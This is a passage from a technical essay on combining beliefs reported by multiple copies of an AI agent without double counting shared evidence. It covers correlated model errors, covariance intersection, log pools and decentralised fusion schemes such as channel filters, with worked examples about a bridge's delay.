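|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.476 |
| 0.81 | 1.14 | 0.522 |
| 0.33 | 1.81 | 0.720 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.923 |

In the overlapping history, where two copies read the same memo, the exact answer was 0.75, which corresponds to an effective number of 1.93. The operator could know this only from the record of what each copy read.

Forecasting research similarly distinguishes measurement error from differences in information. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) accepts measurement error as a reasonable model for repeated estimates from one instrument, but finds that differences in information better explain why forecasters disagree. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) points out that when forecasters have different information, their average is too close to one half, even if each forecaster is well calibrated.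 A common remedy is extremizing, which means pushing the average further from its starting point. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) reports that close collaborators' forecasts need little extremizing, while forecasts from very different sources need a lot. The exponent in the formula above makes the same adjustment.

Bara warns that the discount is exact only in the Gaussian model with equal correlations. It can be wrong for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a foreman's verdict on whether the bridge will be late is right 80% of the time, and each copy reads the foreman's handwriting correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. Ten copies all report that the verdict was "late". Starting from even odds, the probability that the bridge will be late should be 0.80, because the copies have established only what the foreman wrote. The reports correlate at 0.53, so the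 formula gives an effective number of 1.73 and a probability of 0.86, which is higher than the source can support. When the operator knows how reliable the source is, checking the merged belief against that limit is worthwhile.

### Measuring the ceiling with a language model

Bara's experiments used a small model reading short memos about fictional companies. Each company had a true quarterly revenue, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The memo gave one segment's revenue directly, another as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter, and the model had to work out the total. This total differed from the true revenue by a random amount with a standard deviation of 50. The companies were fictional so that the model could know nothing about them from training. The model's typical error when given only a company's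 name was about five times that of always guessing the average.

Bara used 100 companies to estimate the variances and 300 others to compare ways of merging. A naive merge treated all reports as independent. A source-aware merge took into account which memo each report came from and applied the shared-source formula, treating reading errors as unrelated. The main measure was coverage, the fraction of companies whose true revenue fell inside the merge's 95% interval.

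With one memo, the naive merge's coverage fell from 0.940 for a single report to 0.263 for 32 reports, where its typical error was 5.5 times its stated standard deviation. The source-aware merge's coverage stayed between 0.850 and 0.940.

Bara then fixed the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. With one memo, coverage was 0.400 for the naive merge and 0.860 for the source-aware one. With sixteen memos, one per report, coverage was 0.927 for both, so having many reports did no harm when each came from its own memo. Most of the model's misreadings also seem to have been specific to a memo, since a mistake common to all sixteen would have kept coverage down.

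The source-aware merge was still somewhat overconfident because reading errors were correlated. If the errors had been unrelated, the variance of the average should have fallen from 7,627 for one report to 2,678 for 32, but it fell from 9,177 to 7,510. The first 100 companies gave an estimate of 0.719 for γ, and a merge using this estimate had coverage between 0.940 and 0.953 for every number of reports. This result is exploratory because Bara chose to test this version after seeing the simpler one fail, but none of its parameters came from the companies used for testing.

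The estimated variances were 2,518.7 for the memos and 5,107.8 for the readings. Putting them into the formula shows what extra copies are worth.

| Copies | A separate memo each | One memo, unrelated reading errors | One memo, reading errors as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.01 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.42 | 1.20 |
| 32 | 32 | 2.85 | 1.22 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.03 | 1.23 |

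A second copy adds a tenth of an independent report if it reads the same memo as the first copy, and a whole report if it reads a different memo. No matter how many copies read the same memo, their reports together are worth about 1.2 independent reports.

These figures come from one small model, one type of task and synthetic memos, and Bara traces much of the noise to the model's unreliable arithmetic. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, so rereading wouldn't become more valuable. As ν² shrinks, almost all the remaining error comes from the memo, ρ approaches 1, and a second reading adds almost nothing because the first already interpreted the memo correctly. Extra copies may add more when the document is long. Each copy reading a four-hundred-page inspection report could notice something the others missed, but the experiment didn't measure this.

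### Why similar wording is a poor guide

When nobody has recorded the sources, one shortcut is to group similar reports and count each group once. Bara tested a version in which software converts each report's written explanation into a vector, groups reports with similar vectors and averages within each group.

For each of 200 new companies, the four reports came either from one memo or from four. Software then replaced the explanations with template text, in either similar or different wording, and left the numerical estimates unchanged. Changing the wording shifted the average number of groups by 1.43. Going from one memo to four shifted it by only 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When reports from a single memo had different wording, coverage fell by 12.5 percentage points.

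Adjusting how similar two explanations had to be before the software merged them didn't help. The hard cases were pairs of reports from different memos with similar wording, and pairs from the same memo with different wording. At every threshold, the software either wrongly merged at least 84.6% of the first kind or wrongly separated at least 84.6% of the second.

The templates didn't use the memos, so the wording contained no information about a report's origin. The test shows that the method fails when wording doesn't reflect origin, but not how often that happens in explanations that agents write themselves. Bara describes it as a deliberately artificial stress test. An operator who can log which files each copy opened has much better evidence of where a report came from.

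### Repeated samples of one model

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) studied copies that answered from their own knowledge, without the reading material that copies had in the memo experiment. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Errors from two samples of the same model correlated at 0.906. At that correlation, averaging thirty copies is equivalent to averaging 1.10 copies whose errors are uncorrelated. In practice, averaging thirty answers reduced the typical error by 1.7%, while thirty answers with no shared error on each question would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

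The copies don't influence each other. On any given question, the model's typical answer is wrong by some amount, and its samples scatter independently around that answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the errors of two copies were practically uncorrelated once they subtracted the average error for each question and run. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) report the same pattern in the correctness of answers to mathematics problems. The correlation is about 0.40 across problems but only 0.0007 from run to run on a single problem.

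The correlation across questions matters for a merge because the operator doesn't know how wrong the model's typical answer is on the current question. Rerunning that question shows how much the copies' answers vary but not the error they share, so thirty copies that agree closely may all be close to the same wrong number.

Voting has the same weakness. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a small model at each of 500 maths problems. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%, and the vote had mostly settled after 64 attempts. Further attempts only make it more certain that the answer the model is most likely to give will win. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which used models to vote on people's behalf, Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and five runs were no more accurate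 than one for the worst-represented group.

Efforts to make samples differ have had little success. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread of answers in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment but changed the team's error by about 1% at most. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report from a mathematics competition, describes an unsuccessful effort to reduce the correlation between attempts by giving each one a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. Correlation matters because eight attempts that correlate at 0.3 are worth only 2.6 independent votes.

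Fortuna and Bertalanič used fairly small models (3 to 72 billion parameters) with extended reasoning switched off, so their figure of 0.906 shouldn't be applied to a frontier agent that searches and runs code.

### Using different models instead

Replacing some copies with other models helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies, which suggests that the problem may get worse as models improve. A more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found 87% agreement among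 models that answered incorrectly. A majority vote of its 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective number to a panel of nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would produce less than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Giving better judges more weight recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

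In the Fermi problems, errors from different models correlated at 0.591, so thirty different models are worth 1.65 independent reports, compared with 1.10 for thirty copies of one model. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% relative to teams of copies of each one. But Fortuna and Bertalanič found no mixture that did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that even a very large committee keeps some chance of being wrong if errors are positively correlated.

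### Estimating the correlation

An operator can estimate ρ by running several copies on past questions with known answers. Let n be the number of copies per question, W the average variance among the errors of copies answering the same question, and B the variance of the questions' average errors, multiplied by n. Bay and Yearick give the standard estimator,

ρ = (B − W) / (B + (n − 1)W).

Suppose five copies each estimate the delays of 100 finished bridges. The errors of copies working on the same bridge have a variance of 10, and the average errors for each bridge have a variance of 18, so B = 5 × 18 = 90. Then ρ = 80/130 ≈ 0.62, and the five copies are worth about 1.44 independent copies.

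The past questions should resemble the new one, including in how the copies divide the reading. A correlation measured when all the copies read the same file will be too high for copies that each read a different file. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a lower correlation of 0.763 on a small set of questions about counting objects in containers, where averaging cut one model's error by 21.7%. If the operator has no comparable questions and can't say how strong the dependence is, a conservative merge is safer than a guessed ρ.

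A low ρ is also not good in itself, because adding random noise to every copy lowers ρ and raises the effective number while making each report worse. The effective number doesn't reflect that loss, since it counts reports of whatever quality the copies produce. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore credit a method with reducing the common error only if that error itself falls and the team's answer improves.

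### Knowledge in the model's weights

Even copies that never open the same file share one source, their weights, which encode a great deal about bridges, contractors and engineers. Is that knowledge already in the baseline, or can it count as new evidence?

An ideal reasoner's probability before copying would reflect everything it knew, so the corrected product would count that knowledge once. But real agents don't recall everything they know as soon as they hear a question. Suppose that, while working on the bridge, all three copies remember that this contractor finished its last few projects late, a fact with a likelihood ratio of 2. With the separate findings of 4, 6 and 2, they now report odds of 2, 3 and 1. Multiplying these and dividing by the square of the original baseline odds gives 6 / 0.25² = 96, or a probability of 0.990, because the memory is counted three times. Counting it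 once gives the correct odds of 0.25 × 48 × 2 = 24, or a probability of 0.960.

An extra copy that thinks for as long as the others but reads nothing can correct for this. If it also remembers the contractor's history, it ends at odds of 0.5, and the calculation with that baseline is 6 / 0.5² = 24. When only some copies remember the history, the record should list the memory as an item whose root is the model's weights, so that the union counts it once. Discarding recalled facts altogether would also be a mistake, because on Bara's definition the first copy to recall a fact adds information if the other reports don't contain it.

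The same issue affects reports meant only to summarize. A model paraphrasing the engineer's memo may correct a wrong figure without noting the change, and the paraphrase then contains information that the memo didn't. Bara concludes that nobody can certify that a paraphrase adds nothing without either assuming that the model's weights hold no further information about the question or agreeing not to count that information.

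The baseline can't capture everything the weights contribute, however, because they also determine how a copy interprets new evidence. If the model overestimates how reliable engineers' memos are, the error won't show up in a copy that reads nothing, but it will push every copy that reads such a memo in the same direction, even when the memos differ. The operator can't divide this error out as though it were a shared document, but testing the copies on past cases with known outcomes can show how large it usually is.

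## Merging when the overlap is unknown

Sometimes an operator has no record of what the copies read and no past questions for measuring how alike their errors are. The copies may also have read differently worded articles without anyone knowing they all came from one press release. Any figure for the overlap would be a guess. A conservative merge doesn't need that figure. It gives up some of the evidence so that the result won't be overconfident, however much the copies' evidence overlaps.

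Engineers who track moving objects have used conservative merges for decades. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) describes a simulation in which a car and a truck both tracked a van near a junction and exchanged their estimates. When the car merged the estimates as if their errors were independent, it counted the same measurements again after every exchange. The calculated uncertainty of its estimate became so small that new measurements hardly changed the estimate, and the estimated path overshot the corner when the van turned. With a conservative merge, the car's estimate didn't overshoot.

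### Covariance intersection

The conservative method in that simulation is covariance intersection, or CI, which Julier and Uhlmann published in 1997. It takes two estimates with means m₁ and m₂ and precisions τ₁ and τ₂, together with a weight ω between 0 and 1. The merged estimate has

precision τ = ωτ₁ + (1 − ω)τ₂

mean m = [ωτ₁m₁ + (1 − ω)τ₂m₂] / τ.

CI averages the two precisions with weights ω and 1 − ω, whereas a merge that assumes independent errors adds them. Multiplying the first variance by 1/ω and the second by 1/(1 − ω), then merging as if the errors were independent, gives the same result as CI. With equal weights, this doubles both variances before the merge.

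In the earlier example of estimating the bridge's delay, copy A reported 16 days with a precision of 0.02, and copy B reported 14 days with a precision of 0.03.

| Merge of A and B | Mean delay (days) | Standard deviation (days) |
|---|---|---|
| As if errors were independent | 14.8 | 4.5 |
| CI, equal weights | 14.8 | 6.3 |
| CI, all weight on B | 14.0 | 5.8 |

The first two rows have the same mean, 40% of A's estimate plus 60% of B's. Its typical error is 4.5 days if the copies' errors are unrelated and 6.3 days if they are perfectly correlated. CI gives the larger figure because the operator doesn't know which case applies.

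An estimate is conservative if its stated variance is at least as large as its actual mean squared error. Many papers on covariance intersection (CI) call such an estimate "consistent". When an estimate covers several quantities, the condition must hold for every weighted combination of them. CI produces a conservative estimate for any correlation between the inputs, as long as each input is conservative. This requirement on the inputs matters for language models, because if every copy overstates its certainty, the merged estimate may too.

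For a single quantity, the proof takes one line. Let s₁ and s₂ be the copies' standard deviations, and let a and b be the shares of their estimates in the merged mean. The merged error is largest when the copies' errors are perfectly correlated, and its standard deviation is then as₁ + bs₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(as₁ + bs₂)² ≤ a²s₁²/ω + b²s₂²/(1 − ω),

and the right-hand side is exactly the variance that CI states.

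### Choosing the weights

The guarantee holds for any fixed ω, so people usually choose the ω that minimizes the stated uncertainty. For a single quantity, this puts all the weight on the more precise estimate. In the example, the operator would use only B's report.

CI gains more when the copies are certain about different things. Suppose A studied the bridge's schedule and B studied its accounts. A's estimates have standard deviations of 4 days for the delay and $8 million for the cost overrun, while B's have 8 days and $4 million. Assume that each copy's two errors are unrelated and that the baseline is too vague to matter. With equal weights, CI gives standard deviations of 5.1 days and $5.1 million. If A's errors were independent of B's, the merged standard deviations would be 3.6 days and $3.6 million.

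CI's standard deviation for the delay is larger than A's 4 days, so an operator who cares only about the delay should use A's estimate. CI helps when the delay and the overrun matter together. Suppose the contractor owes $1 million for each day of delay, and the operator wants to estimate the total of the penalty and the overrun. The standard deviation of that total is $8.9 million using either copy alone. It could be as high as $8 million using A's delay and B's overrun, because their errors might be perfectly correlated. CI guarantees that it is at most $7.2 million. But CI gains almost nothing when the copies are certain about the same things, as copies with the same assignment usually are.

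With several quantities, the operator also has to choose what "smallest" means. Common choices are the sum of the variances and the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume of the region of uncertainty. The determinant suits quantities with different units, such as days and dollars, because changing the units doesn't change the best weight. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) uses the logarithm of the determinant to choose weights when robots merge their estimates of where obstacles are.

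With more than two copies, the weights still sum to one, and choosing them all together works best. In an example from Forsling and colleagues, merging three estimates two at a time, with the best weight at each step, gives a total variance of 8.41, while merging all three at once gives 7.89.

Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that, for two estimates with completely unknown correlation, no linear combination can give the same guarantee as CI with less uncertainty. A method that gives less uncertainty must either use extra information or be overconfident for some correlations. The proof doesn't extend to three estimates, where their counterexample suggests that a better method may exist. *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (2025) reports that CI is also optimal when the estimates cover only parts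 of the unknown state.

### Why the log pool is conservative

Raising a normal density to the power w multiplies its precision by w, and multiplying normal densities adds their precisions. CI is therefore the log pool applied to normal distributions, as Koliander and colleagues note. So the log pool, which external Bayesianity singles out, is also the standard safeguard against double counting.

The log pool can both satisfy external Bayesianity and merge conservatively because its weights sum to one, so evidence in every report has a total exponent of one and is counted once. In the test for external Bayesianity, that evidence is an announcement that every copy is known to have read, while in a conservative merge it might be a memo that every copy read without the operator knowing.

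In a log pool, the exponent on each piece of evidence is the total weight of the copies that saw it, so evidence that reached only some copies counts at less than full strength. In the version of the bridge example where A and B read the same memo, equal weights give the memo an exponent of two-thirds and the budget notice and photograph one-third each. No exponent can exceed one, however the evidence overlaps, so the log pool can't double count.

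### What caution costs

For the bridge, the log pool gives 0.476 when the evidence supports 0.923 or, if A and B read the same memo, 0.75.

The loss grows with the number of copies, because the log pool reduces n separate findings to one of average strength. For numerical estimates of equal precision, CI gives the same standard deviation however many copies report. If the errors are unrelated, the true standard deviation is smaller by a factor of the square root of n, so with sixteen copies CI gives four times the true value.

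Copies that find nothing make the log pool even worse. If a fourth copy investigates the bridge and reports the baseline of 0.2, the pool falls from 0.476 to 0.397, while the baseline-corrected product does not change. An operator who knows that a copy found nothing relevant can give it a weight of zero.

Choosing weights by confidence is riskier for a yes-or-no question than in the simple normal model, where a copy's precision depends on how much evidence it has, not on which way the evidence points. A copy may report a probability near 0 or 1 because it badly misread the evidence, and if the most extreme copy gets all the weight, the merged belief will repeat that mistake. *Composite Bayesian inference* (Roche, 2019) assumes that the weights don't depend on the data. An operator can ensure this by fixing the weights before the reports arrive.

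A conservative merge can lead to a less safe decision. Suppose the baseline probability of a dangerous crack in the bridge is 1%, and three copies each find separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20. Together, the evidence supports a probability of 98.8%, but the log pool gives 16.8%. An engineer who closes the bridge only above 50% would leave it open.

### Beliefs that are not normal distributions

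The argument about exponents applies to all distributions, not only normal ones, so a log pool whose weights sum to one never counts an item more than once. The pool also gives the true answer at least the weighted geometric average of the probabilities that the copies gave it. This is because the weighted geometric averages for all the possible answers sum to one or less, so rescaling them to sum to one never lowers them. If forecasts are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave the true answer, as is common, the pool's score is therefore at least the weighted average of the copies' scores.

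But a merge that avoids double counting can still be overconfident if it undercounts evidence on one side. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a baseline of 0.5, and two independent memos each point to the right answer 90% of the time. Copy A reads the first memo and copy B reads both. When the memos disagree, A gives the first memo's answer a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.5. The equally weighted log pool gives 0.75 because it counts the first memo fully and the second at half strength. The correct probability is 0.5, since the two memos cancel out.

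The pool is overconfident on average over many questions, not just in this case, even though both copies are perfectly calibrated. It always favours the first memo's answer, so it is right 90% of the time. But it assigns that answer a probability of 0.964 when the memos agree and 0.75 when they don't, which averages almost 0.93. CI's guarantee about stated variance has no direct equivalent here.

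Taylor and Bishop proposed a wider family of merges, called homogeneous functionals, for arbitrary distributions with unknown dependence. The defining property is that multiplying every input by a common factor multiplies the output by the same factor, before rescaling. One such merge is the power mean,

merged(H) ∝ [w₁p₁(H)^q + … + wₙpₙ(H)^q]^(1/q),

with weights that sum to one. It becomes the linear pool when q is 1 and the log pool as q approaches 0. The linear pool can belong to this family without being externally Bayesian because each copy rescales its own report after updating. A shared factor still counts once, but the rescaling changes how much influence each copy has.

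*Formal Definitions of Conservative Probability Distribution Functions (PDFs)* (2019) proves that every power mean is conservative in a weak sense. For the bridge, the choice of q hardly matters, since every power mean with equal weights gives between 0.45 and 0.48. Forsling and colleagues still list merging non-normal distributions as an open problem, because it lacks a proper definition of conservatism and so has no guarantee as strong as CI's.

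### When part of the dependence is known

An operator who knows something about the overlap can get a tighter result. The simplest way is to apply the weights to the likelihood ratios and include the baseline separately:

merged odds = baseline odds × LR₁^w₁ × LR₂^w₂ × … × LRₙ^wₙ.

This rule is the same as the log pool when the weights sum to one, and the same as the baseline-corrected product when every weight is one. It counts the baseline once regardless of the weights, so the weights can safely sum to more than one as long as no item of evidence gets a combined weight above one.

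If the operator gave each document to at most two copies, a weight of 1/2 for every copy is enough to prevent double counting. For a hundred copies, the weights would sum to 50 instead of 1. The next table applies this to the bridge.

| What the operator knows | Weights for A, B and C | Merged probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the overlap | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.476 |
| No item reached more than two copies | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.634 |
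| Only A and B may share evidence | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 0.710 |
| No items are shared | 1, 1, 1 | 0.923 |

The first three rows stay below 0.75, the correct answer if A and B read the same memo. An operator who guessed a total weight of 2 and divided it equally would get 0.768, slightly too high in that case. Roche suggests learning the weights from past cases where possible, by choosing those that give the true answers the highest probability. Learned weights can account for redundancy, but they are estimates, so they lack the guarantee that comes from knowing which copies received each document.

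For numerical estimates, split covariance intersection (split CI) separates each error into a part known to be independent and a part that may be shared, and adds a safety margin only to the second. In the earlier example of a construction schedule, the engineer's error had a variance of 36 and each copy's reading error had a variance of 64. Suppose two copies each read a schedule, and the operator doesn't know whether it was the same one. Ordinary CI gives a merged variance of 100, no better than one copy's. Split CI with equal weights doubles only the engineer's part, so each estimate has a variance of 64 + 72 = 136, and the merged variance is 68. This is exact if the copies read the same schedule, and cautious if they read different ones with unrelated errors.

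The part treated as independent must actually be independent, but in Bara's experiments with company memos, copies of one model often misread a memo in the same way. An operator who can't separate the two parts may still be able to set an upper limit on the correlation between the copies' total errors. In this example, a limit of 0.36 also gives a merged variance of 68. A limit of 1 gives ordinary CI, and a limit of 0 gives the independent merge.

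Inverse covariance intersection relies on knowing that the estimates are correlated because they contain some of the same information. Noack, Sijs and colleagues developed it in *Decentralized Data Fusion with Inverse Covariance Intersection*. It works like dividing out a known overlap, but uses a bound in place of the unknown shared belief. The shared evidence alone can't be more precise than either copy's full estimate, so its variance is at least as large as any weighted average of the copies' variances. For the copies that studied the schedule and the accounts, the equally weighted average is (16 + 64)/2 = 40 for each quantity. The merged precision is then 1/16 + 1/64 − 1/40, which gives a standard deviation of 4.3, compared with 5.1 for CI.

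This fits copies that share documents and a baseline but have otherwise unrelated errors, so it doesn't fit copies that make the same kind of mistake in different documents. An earlier method subtracts the largest amount of information, measured by volume, that the estimates could share. Forsling and colleagues explain that the result can still be overconfident, because the information the estimates actually share might be greater in some directions than what was subtracted.

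*Overlapping Covariance Intersection* (Pedroso, Batista and Heemels, 2026) presents the newest variant, which handles partial knowledge from several sources about how errors vary together. Its example is a group of vehicles that each estimate their position partly from measurements relative to their neighbours. Each vehicle keeps a bound on how its own errors and its neighbours' errors vary together, and sends that bound to the others. The bounds overlap because some cover the same vehicles. For copies of an agent, one set of past questions might give a bound on how A's and B's errors vary together, and another set might give one for B and C.

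The method represents each bound as an ellipsoid, which may extend infinitely in directions the bound doesn't cover. Every possible pattern of errors must fit inside all the ellipsoids. The method then looks for one ellipsoid that encloses their intersection and leads to the best merge. In one numerical example, it guarantees a variance of 0.92, compared with 4.83 for split CI. Pedroso and colleagues call the comparison unfair because split CI uses less of the available information. They also limit the search to a convenient family of ellipsoids, so the result isn't always the best possible. A companion paper, *A Unified Family-optimal Solution to Covariance Intersection Problems with Semidefinite Programming* (Pedroso, Heemels and Batista, 2026), brings ordinary, split and overlapping CI into one optimisation framework.

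### Paying for caution or for better records

Some researchers think that guarding against every possible correlation is too cautious. In *A Bayesian Approach to Data Fusion in Sensor Networks*, Weng and Djurić (2013) assign a prior distribution to the unknown correlation and average over it, which works better than CI in their simulations. In the bridge example, this is like averaging the two histories to get 0.84, which is a reasonable guess only if the operator has some basis for the prior.

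*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) instead finds the best merge for a worst-case correlation, and gives an example in which CI's bound is very conservative. Forsling and colleagues reply that there is usually more than one worst case, so methods of this kind can't guarantee a conservative result in general. How much that matters depends on how much harm each type of mistake would do. Caution is a reasonable choice if an overconfident merge would end an investigation early and the copies can keep searching with little effort, but in the cracked bridge example, caution is the more dangerous mistake.

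The operator can instead find out what the overlap is. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes the gap between CI and the independent merge as what is lost by not knowing the correlation, and therefore as a reason to measure it. Networks of vehicles often can't keep track of which sensor contributed what, because they exchange too much data in too many directions. Copies of an AI agent usually run on the operator's own software, which opens files and web pages for them and can easily log each one. In the bridge example, an evidence record would let the operator compute the correct answer instead of 0.476. The benefit grows with the number of copies, so improving the records is usually the better choice for an operator who controls them.

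Records still leave some overlap unknown, but the operator can limit a conservative merge to that part. Suppose the record for the bridge contains the engineer's memo (4), the site photograph (2) and five news articles with a ratio of 3 each. The memo and photograph are independent of the articles and of each other, but the articles may all come from one press release. The operator can take the geometric average of the five articles' ratios, which is 3, and count the other two items in full. The odds are then 0.25 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 6, or a probability of 0.857. Treating all five articles as independent would give a probability of 0.998. If the operator keeps the individual ratios and later learns that one article rests on a reporter's own interview, they can count that article separately, which raises the probability to 0.947.

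## Merging across a swarm with no central record

In some swarms, no coordinator collects the copies' reports. Each copy talks to a few neighbours, adjusts its belief and passes the new belief on, so every copy acts as a local merging point, as Koliander and colleagues describe. No single machine's failure would then stop the whole swarm. But a copy can't see where a neighbour's belief originated, and the source may be the copy itself.

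### How evidence returns to its source

Suppose A sends its beliefs to B, B to C, and C to A. All three start from baseline odds of 1:4 that the bridge will open late, and only A has found any evidence, the engineer's memo, which has a likelihood ratio of 4. A moves to odds of 1 and tells B. B divides out the baseline, gets a ratio of 4 and also moves to odds of 1. B tells C, which does the same. When C reports to A, A gets a ratio of 4 and multiplies its own odds by it, which counts its own memo again. A now has odds of 4, as though its evidence had a ratio of 16. It gives a late opening a probability of 0.8, but the memo supports only 0.5. After a second lap, the ratio is 4,096 and the probability is 0.999.

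Sensor-network researchers call this form of double counting data incest. In *Managing data incest in a distributed sensor network*, McLaughlin, Krishnamurthy and Challa (2003) warn that it usually makes a network more confident in a biased estimate. In *Data incest removal in a survivable estimation fusion architecture*, McLaughlin, Evans and Krishnamurthy (2003) address how to remove it. Their follow-up, *A graph theoretic approach to data incest management in network centric warfare* (2005), covers networks where message delays vary.

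Data incest can occur without a ring. In *Distributed Fusion Architectures and Algorithms for Target Tracking*, Liggins, Chong and colleagues describe an observer who tells two others about a possible target, with medium confidence. A fourth party hears the same report from both and raises the confidence to high.

### A memory for each link

The channel filter, which Grime and Durrant-Whyte described in 1994, gives each link between two copies a memory of what has already crossed it. The memory holds one belief, which starts at the baseline. When a belief arrives, the receiver updates by

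new odds = own odds × odds received / odds in the link's memory,

and the link then stores the odds it has just carried. This is the earlier rule for dividing out a known overlap, with the link's memory as the divisor.

In the separate history of the bridge, copies A, B and C have odds of 1, 1.5 and 0.5. In this example, they are connected in a line, A–B–C.

| Message | Odds sent | Link's memory | Receiver's new odds |
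|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 × 1 / 0.25 = 6 |
| C to B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 6 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 12 |
| B to A | 12 | 1 | 1 × 12 / 1 = 12 |
| B to C | 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 12 / 0.5 = 12 |

All three copies end at odds of 12, the pooled-evidence posterior, although A and C never exchanged messages with each other. If B sends its belief to A again, A multiplies its odds by 12/12, which leaves them unchanged. If the memories had started at even odds instead of the baseline, the exchange would have ended at odds of 0.75, the product rule's result.

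*Multi Sensor Data Fusion* (Durrant-Whyte, 2001) explains why the method is exact on a tree, a network with only one route between any two copies. Cutting a link in a tree splits the network in two, so anything one side learned from the other must have crossed that link. The amount sent over a link stays the same as the network grows, because each copy merges what it has received before passing it on.

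This method requires two conditions. First, the copies' original findings must be separate, because a link's record covers only what was sent over it. If A and B had each read the engineer's memo, the exchange would still end at odds of 12 when the correct odds are 3. Second, the thing they are estimating must stay fixed, like the answer to "Will the bridge open late?", rather than change over time, like the number of workers on site. Makarenko, Brooks and colleagues note in *Decentralised Data Fusion* that for something that changes randomly over time, the standard filter is exact only when the copies communicate after every observation.

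### What happens on a loop

Now add a link between A and C, and suppose again that only A has found anything. A's message raises B's odds to 1, and B's message raises C's to 1. Then C writes to A over the new link. The memo has never crossed that link, so the link's memory is still at the baseline. The filter therefore treats the memo as new, and A moves to 1 × 1 / 0.25 = 4. The ratio of 4 has become 16 again. The filters slow the growth but don't stop it. A second lap takes the ratio to 64 instead of 4,096, and after ten laps A's odds are about a million to one from a single memo.

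Sometimes the messages don't contain enough information to fix this. Suppose A tells B and C about the memo, B adds its lawsuit, C adds its photograph, and both report to a fourth copy, D. The reported ratios, 24 and 8, multiply to 192, but the three findings together have a ratio of 48. D needs to divide by the memo's ratio of 4, but it can't learn that number if A never reports to D. *Optimal Data Incest Removal in Bayesian Decentralized Estimation Over a Sensor Network* (Brehard and Krishnamurthy, 2007) derives a necessary and sufficient condition on the network's shape for removing such double counting optimally, and its method requires a lot of storage at each sensor. Liggins and colleagues describe a case of cyclic communication in which the overlap between two nodes depends on three earlier estimates, so the nodes have to send their processing history along with their beliefs. In their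 experience, sending only the recent history loses little.

Durrant-Whyte lists three remedies for loops:

- **Tag the evidence.** Each copy keeps its own evidence record and passes items on, so an item that comes back has a familiar identifier and changes nothing.
- **Use a spanning tree.** The copies agree to ignore enough links that only one route remains between any two of them, and run channel filters on the rest.
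- **Merge conservatively.** Each copy uses covariance intersection or a log pool, which is safe however the messages travelled.

The costs are very different. Suppose 200 copies each find ten items bearing on a yes-or-no question.

| Remedy | Messages | Memory across the swarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged evidence | At least 398,000 deliveries of an item | 400,000 items | Exact |
| Spanning tree | 398 probabilities | 398 link memories, one at each end | Exact if findings are separate |
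| Conservative merge | One probability each way per link, every round | Current beliefs only | Undercounts separate findings |

The first row is large because each of 2,000 items has to reach 199 other copies. The tree needs one message inwards and one outwards on each of its 199 links.

Durrant-Whyte rejects tagging for large networks, which is reasonable for radar measurements, but copies of a language model produce far fewer items. If each item is about 800 characters long, like the summaries in Murphy's forecasting experiment, 2,000 items come to 1.6 million characters for each copy. That is a lot for a model to read, but it fits in a small file, and software can check the identifiers without a model reading anything. Tagging also handles documents that two copies found separately, which neither of the other exact calculations in this section can do.

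A tree is slower than a network that uses all its links, and one broken link cuts it in two. Durrant-Whyte recommends choosing short routes and activating unused links after a failure. Makarenko and colleagues simulated 200 sensing platforms that built their own spanning tree. Platforms near the target had the most information, which flowed outwards from them. When the target moved, the platforms' estimates lagged behind a central estimate and caught up once observations stopped.

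### Log-linear learning

A swarm can also merge conservatively on purpose and go on exchanging beliefs as evidence arrives. In log-linear learning, each copy takes a log pool of its own belief and its neighbours' beliefs, then updates on whatever it has just found:

new odds = weighted geometric mean of the odds × likelihood ratio of its own new evidence.

A fully Bayesian copy would have to track every message it had received and work out what each implied about the sender's evidence. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026) summarises an argument for the simpler rule. The argument assumes that agents have imperfect recall, meaning that they treat a neighbour's current belief as a sufficient summary of everything that neighbour has observed. Under three further restrictions on how agents process their neighbours' information, the rule must be log-linear. The rule also requires little communication,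 since in each round a copy sends its neighbours one number per hypothesis, however much evidence lies behind it.

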